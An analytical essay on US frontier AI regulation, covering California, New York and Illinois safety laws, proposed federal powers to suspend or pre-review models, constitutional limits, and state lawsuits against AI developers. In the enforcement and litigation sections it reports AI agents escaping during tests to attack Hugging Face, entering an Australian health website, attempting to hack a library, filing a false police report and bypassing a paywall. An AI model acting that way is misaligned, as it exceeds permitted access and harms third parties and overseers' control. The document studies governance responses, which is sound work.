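Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the framework is adequate.

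The audits could still be the most useful part of the three laws. An auditor can read the unredacted documents and check whether the people named in the framework have the authority it gives them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If Larkfield had skipped a promised test, the state would have a good chance of learning about it without a whistleblower, though perhaps months after the launch.

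Larkfield would choose and pay its own auditor. The Act prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

### Fines, filings and the power to stop a release

Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be at most about 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would be 0.15% of Larkfield's revenue, compared with the European ceiling of 3%.

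A state could seek a larger penalty by alleging several violations. None of the Acts specifies how to count them, so a judge might treat one reckless launch as a single violation or count each skipped safeguard separately. Either way, the Acts let the Attorney General sue only for money, and a company that pays can keep selling the model.

From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither state's Act lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. After a hearing, a company that never files can be charged $1,000 a day.

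New York's office can also write new reporting rules and could require developers to send it information after an incident. These powers could make the state much better informed without a new statute, but they would not give the office a veto.

### What legislators gave up

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, along with safety testing of some models before release and third-party audits. It would also have put obligations on companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS notes. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy.

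Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the more modest SB 53. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, so developers only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 was weaker on safety and liability after the industry lobbied against it. Wiener defended the law as still "doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

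In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Larkfield would break a rule like this by launching, whatever commitments its framework contained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

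The amendment removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also replaced a test based on computation with the $500 million revenue threshold, which covers fewer companies, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The old maximum for a repeat violation, 1.5% of Larkfield's revenue, might have made its executives hesitate, but the present one probably wouldn't.

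One argument for these compromises is that California's strict bill never became law, while its modest one gave the state a framework it can enforce and later strengthen. Compatible laws also spare developers from following three different safety regimes. But the states copied one another's gaps as well as their strengths, and the attack on Hugging Face soon exposed one of those gaps.

### Enforcement so far

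As of early December 2026, no penalty case under SB 53 appears to have become public, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. Outsiders can't easily tell how much is happening in private, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised summaries of these reports from 1 January 2027.

The July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the models had deceived their developer, but would also have to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied either.

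In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not a less damaging escape.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack, but under public nuisance and unfair competition law rather than SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He is asking for a court order to change the company's practices, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

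### California's plans for stronger powers

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up standards and a state registry for independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). He also ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, including research into how to shut down a dangerous model. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

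The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

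These powers would fill most of the gaps in SB 53. A shutdown order could stop a model before anyone had sued, and state standards would prevent a company from meeting its duties by promising very little. But these are only proposals that the legislature would have to pass. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any such law.

### Executive Order 14365

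President Trump opposes most state regulation of AI. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and said that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

Trump's executive order cannot override a state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A federal regulation can too, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot create a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. If Larkfield broke SB 53, it could not use the order as a defense. Trump in effect accepted this limit when he told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt the states.

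In the meantime, the president told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid for some other reason. The order suggests that state laws may burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or otherwise be unlawful. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

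The Commerce Clause argument looks weak against SB 53, which treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the affected farmers were outside the state. There is also little federal regulation of frontier safety for a state law to conflict with. The First Amendment argument is more serious, because SB 53 makes companies publish their views on the dangers of their own products. Even if that argument succeeded, a court might strike down the publishing duty and leave other parts of the Act in force.

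Funding conditions may work better than lawsuits at stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money. A state that accepted would not have to repeal its law.

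SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency buying a model could therefore include secrecy terms in the contract that override some of California's disclosure rules for that model.

The pressure has had mixed results. In May 2026, Colorado narrowed its law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, while Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging the law in federal court. A magistrate judge had already blocked enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Illinois still enacted SB 315 seven months after Trump's order.

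### The White House letter to Utah

The White House had more success against Utah's HB 286, which had not yet passed. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same computation and revenue thresholds as the other states. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. They would also have had to report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

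On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the majority leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter had no legal force, but Republican senators had their own reasons not to defy a Republican president.

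It did less to discourage Fiefia or his voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will be in the Senate when it next considers an AI bill.

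## Proposed federal powers to block a model

Several bills in Congress would give federal officials a power written specifically to keep a dangerous AI model out of use, which they lacked in June. Some would let officials suspend a model in an emergency, and others would make developers submit models for review before release. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

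### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill sets the same levels of death, injury and damage as California does. An order would work as follows:

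1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
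3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but must obey in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

No court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The hearing offers limited protection, because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome or picks the officer who conducts the hearing.

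Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. After six days, Larkfield could owe $60 million, as much as the maximum European fine. A wilful violation could also bring up to 10 years in prison. An order would normally also cover models the developer later trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so Larkfield could not escape it by training a close copy under another name.

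The Secretary could act only on known dangers. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These would include any loss of control of a model, which California counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified under the federal definition. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

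Employees could report incidents confidentially, but the bill would not protect them from dismissal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, finds this odd because the bill sets up the reporting channel, and suggests restoring the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the bill's rules.

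### Review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licensing system. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations first, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

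In September, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

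Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and the board's supporters could then try again.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | American AI Security Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The government; details unsettled |
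| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities | That the model is unsafe |
| When | At any time, including during training | Before release or after a major change | Before release |
| Developer's protection | Hearing, then federal court | Release if officials miss the deadline | Federal court |
| Position in early December | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | In two House committees | No published text |

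Democrat Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

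### Approval or suspension

An approval system delays the developer and its customers because the model can't be sold while officials decide whether to approve it. Under a suspension power, the developer can sell the model unless officials find a danger, so the public is exposed to any danger they miss.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares AI approval to the American systems for certifying aircraft, testing drugs and licensing nuclear reactors. The drug system is the most useful comparison, because regulators deal with the company at several stages before the product is finished. But drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and there is no equally reliable way to test whether a model will help start an epidemic.

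Under the Gottheimer bill, the NSA would receive Larkfield's model before launch and examine whether it could help make a biological weapon, so it would have a good chance of finding the weak filters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the launch overnight, but would first have to learn about the virus, perhaps from an employee with no federal protection.

For a model that stays inside the company, an emergency order is more useful than review before release. Review would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during tests, but an emergency order could have halted those tests. For published weights, only requiring approval before release works.

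A sensible law would therefore need both approval and suspension powers. Because publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, the law could require approval before a developer publishes those of a highly capable model. It could rely on early testing and emergency suspension for models that run on the developer's own servers. Most releases would then not need government approval.

### The Atlantic Council's limits and the Fable 5 case

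The Atlantic Council wrote its proposals for emergency orders in response to the Fable 5 shutdown, so they can be tested against the timeline of that case. The Commerce Department sent its letter on the evening of 12 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July.

The first proposal is to publish criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a flaw the company can patch from a national-security emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. With public criteria, both sides would have had to argue about the same question, although the criteria would not have settled whether Anthropic was right.

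Officials would then have had to state in writing that Fable was causing "broad, ongoing harm", which they probably could not have done. The known evidence was a demonstration by Amazon's researchers, and the government identified no attack that had used it. The Atlantic Council thinks the restriction might still have happened, but the order looks unlawful under the Council's own wording. The FRONTIER Act's test of "present or impending" risk would avoid this problem.

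Notice within 48 hours would have put the finding before the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers by the evening of Sunday 14 June. Congress could not have cancelled the order by itself, but members could have questioned officials while Fable was still offline. Kessler instead defended the decision to a House committee in July, after the shutdown had ended.

A 30-day expiry would not have shortened the shutdown, because the order would have ended on 12 July, 11 days after Anthropic got Fable back. It might have gotten Anthropic better terms, because the company could have refused some of Lutnick's conditions and waited, although waiting would have been expensive.

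The FRONTIER Act might have helped Anthropic more in one respect. An order under the Act must state what would lead the Secretary to lift it and describe any fix that would remove the danger, so Anthropic would have known from the first evening what its new filter had to achieve. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have had to answer within 14 days. But a provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, so the whole episode could have passed without a judge reviewing the evidence.

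The bill might not have applied to Lutnick's letter. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and keep using export controls, unless a court decided that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Congress could close this gap by extending the bill to every national-security restriction on a model's general availability.

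### Ceilings, floors and what each side wants

Preemption of state AI laws is the main thing that supporters of federal safety rules can offer the industry. Technology companies want one set of rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. After that vote, preemption was unlikely to pass unless Congress gave something in return. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do.

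Their first version, in June, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The audit requirement would have expired at the same time as the ban on state regulation.

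The July bill is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. The bill would not affect state rules on how deployers use AI or state laws that protect children. As worded, it also would not bar a state power to shut down a model in an emergency, because that falls outside the three areas.

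This is a federal ceiling, because states may not go above the federal standard. Trahan's revision, which she summarised on 19 November, would replace it with a floor. The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill keeps its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours.

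It will sometimes be hard to tell which law is more protective. For example, a state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide in such a case. Unless the bill assigns the decision to an agency, judges will have to make it, and developers would follow both laws in the meantime.

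A federal floor gives the industry much less than it wanted. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants a consistent national standard and argues that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both views in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

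The November elections strengthened Trahan's position. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In September he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

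Trahan could probably pass a floor through the new House without him, but she would need Republican votes after that. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Members had not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas belonged in a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). One possible compromise would set a ceiling on reporting rules, where uniformity saves money, and a floor for everything else.

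### Constitutional limits

Any power to block models needs a clear basis in statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must show "clear congressional authorization" for certain far-reaching decisions, a rule called the major questions doctrine. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a threat to AI rules. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system. The FRONTIER Act would meet the doctrine's requirement for emergency orders, because it specifies which official can act, what that official can do, and what triggers the power.

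Free speech is a harder problem because the First Amendment sets an especially high bar for prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with one, but not the weights. They expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures, even if some of this is speech. They are less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

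Mark and Scher's evidence includes a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A trial judge ruled that his software was speech. Mark and Scher emphasise that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which suggests that model weights may not count as speech either. But the appeals court also struck down the licensing rules, partly because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadlines. The court later withdrew that decision, so it is not binding, but it suggests that a court might reject a vague licensing scheme for AI.

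TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, takes a much broader view of what counts as speech in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). It argues that if a model's words had no protection, the government could dictate what every chatbot must and must not say. The danger is real, since Chinese regulators already test chatbots' answers about politics. An American official with a general power to call models "unsafe" might be tempted to do something similar.

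But protecting a chatbot's opinions doesn't require protecting everything a model does. An agent that breaks into a company's servers is not expressing a view, and instructions for making a particular virus are much closer to help with a crime than to political debate. TechFreedom's argument therefore supports narrowing the conditions for using the power more than rejecting the power. It also counts against suspending a whole model when officials could restrict one use, because a suspension would also block millions of lawful answers.

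Good procedure would help even on TechFreedom's view. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the censor. The Gottheimer bill's deadline and automatic release fit these requirements fairly well. The FRONTIER Act fits them badly because it delays court review, though it lets a company argue at any time that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional.

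The last limit is due process, which generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. Mark and Scher consider this risk negligible for approval systems, but advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suspension seems easier to challenge, because a company with paying customers has more to lose than one waiting for its first approval. Courts usually let officials act first in an emergency if a fair hearing follows soon, so a hearing before someone independent of the Secretary would make the FRONTIER Act less vulnerable to a due process challenge.

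Mark and Scher's analysis calls for some caution because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tighter limits on AI, and because Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the notice published with the paper, calls the paper a starting point. Their general conclusion still seems right, since even the free-speech objections support narrower powers and faster review rather than no power at all.

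### Objections to an approval body

The most predictable drawback of requiring approval is delay. Sixty days is a long time when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a model that finds security flaws can be used to protect hospitals as well as attack them. The Gottheimer bill limits the delay with a deadline, but an understaffed NSA could miss it and allow a dangerous model to be released. More testers would help more than a longer deadline, because a slow agency would use up the extra time too.

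Critics also fear political favouritism, and the Fable case gives them reason to. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, the bill's main technical regulator, and could overrule the Under Secretary's advice. Written reasons and published final orders would make favouritism easier to expose, but the Secretary could still ignore a danger at a favoured company. Political pressure would also remain if Congress did nothing, because officials can already apply it through export-control letters and private requests.

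Capture is slower and harder to see. It happens when a regulator comes to share the outlook of the companies it regulates, often because they employ most of the experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers, and the bill would protect those verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they missed. In return, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry, and would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. This penalty would be strong only if officials were willing to impose it on one of the few firms able to do the work.

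Large companies can also get through a review that would exhaust a small company's resources. The bills partly address this objection by covering only very expensive models. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties start at $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue over three years. But a developer of any size that publishes weights might struggle with a review, because it cannot promise to fix a model later.

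OpenAI has called for mandatory federal testing, which may well serve its own interests. It has the staff and money to get through testing that would slow a newer rival, and a government test result could help it in court after an accident. Federal testing could also replace state laws, and OpenAI opposed California's strictest bill in 2024. But this August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in testing, a change that would have covered its own worst incident. The proposal for federal testing could also be right even if OpenAI's reasons are selfish. Its motives would be easier to trust if it also supported a federal floor that states could exceed and a tester with the power to refuse a release.

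## Courts and attorneys general

A judge can already order a company to stop breaking the law and can jail executives who defy the order. But someone with a right to sue must first bring a case and show that the company is breaking, or is about to break, an existing law. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have stopped a developer from training or releasing a frontier model on safety grounds, although several plaintiffs have asked for such an order.

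### Damages, injunctions and consent orders

Damages are money for harm that has already happened. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A consent order is a settlement that a judge or an agency turns into an order, so breaking it carries a penalty. An ordinary private settlement is only a contract, often confidential, so the other side would have to sue again over a breach.

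| | Damages | Injunction | Consent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek it | People the company has harmed, and sometimes a state | Anyone the relevant law allows to sue, including attorneys general | The parties to a case, or an agency threatening one |
| What they must prove | That the company broke a duty and caused the harm | For a temporary order, a good chance of winning and usually harm that money can't repair; for a permanent one, the whole case | Nothing, if the company agrees |
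| How long it takes | Usually years | Days to months for a temporary order, often years for a permanent one | As long as the negotiations |
| Effect on future models | Only the prospect of paying again | Can cover them if the order describes them clearly | Can cover them if the company accepts that |

If Larkfield's model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims could sue for damages. They would have to show that the culprit used that model and probably couldn't have succeeded without it. In the week before the launch, nobody would have an injury to sue over. California's Attorney General could sue without an injured client, and a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two. But the Attorney General would have to know about the virus and persuade the judge that the launch would break some law, such as the one against public nuisances (conduct that endangers a whole community).

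### The Character.AI case

The best-known private case to produce a ruling is Megan Garcia's suit against Google and Character Technologies, which runs the entertainment chatbot app Character.AI. Garcia sued in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the app's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead, including product-liability claims about the app's design. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

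Conway did not find the companies liable or order any change to the chatbot. The companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. The lawsuits very likely contributed to that decision, but no judge required it, and no public order stops the company from reversing it.

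### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint makes ten claims, all under state law. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and gave advice on murder, and that OpenAI called it safe for teenagers while knowing it was not. To prove deception, Florida must show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. To prove a design defect, it can show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits.

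Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Such penalties add up quickly when a product has millions of users. In a comparable case against Meta, a New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million, and the state later won an order for another $567 million to repair the public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The process took more than two and a half years from New Mexico's filing in December 2023.

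A dispute over which court should hear Florida's case against OpenAI took up the case's first summer. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to last until the trial ends. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and a third party's approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and warn users of the chatbot's risks at every login. ChatGPT could no longer refer to itself in the first person. Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, because Florida's consumer-protection law expressly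 provides for injunctions.

The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's escaped agents. In June one of them got into an Australian government website that held private healthcare information. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a routine disclosure inbox.

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

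Florida's request about training goes well beyond the claims in its lawsuit, which are mainly about what ChatGPT says to users and what OpenAI says about ChatGPT. A judge who agreed that OpenAI had misled parents would normally order it to stop misleading them, rather than to get permission for its next training run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, injunctions under the Florida law are "effective throughout the state", which suggests they have no force elsewhere. The request about minors fits the claims much better. The ban on first-person language would probably face the strongest free-speech objection, because a court would be dictating the chatbot's words.

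### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026). Like Florida, they rely on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law.

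The states want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). Some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Their most ambitious request is an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values (Report.az, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so the order would amount to a ban.

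None of these requests appears to have produced an order so far. Eight judges could also reach different results. OpenAI could offer a different ChatGPT in Iowa, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each state, so one broad order about training might change what it does everywhere.

A joint settlement may be more likely. In 1998 the large tobacco companies settled with 46 states and accepted limits on advertising that Congress had never imposed. A similar agreement with OpenAI could cover future models without any state having to prove its case. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack may give the states more leverage over training, because it concerns what OpenAI's agents did during tests and OpenAI is based in California.

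### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The law lets plaintiffs base claims on duties in other laws, including some they couldn't enforce directly. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on safe frontier AI and unauthorised access to computers (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence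 that the AI acted autonomously.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) argues that the court can act now instead of waiting for mass casualties.

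The order would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. It would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Existing products would stay on sale. A company must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, so the court would need a way to measure "more capable". This could be difficult because a new model may be better than the old one at programming but worse at biology.

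The nonprofits must show standing, the right to bring the case, though this may not be the hardest part of the case. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a medical association's case against the insurer Aetna. Money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count, so each group will need records of other costs.

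A more serious problem is that California judges can decline to grant an injunction under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies will argue that freezing an entire industry would do that. They can add that the legislature chose SB 53, which lets development continue under published frameworks. When a plaintiff in Hawaii sued in 2025 to block ChatGPT there, OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

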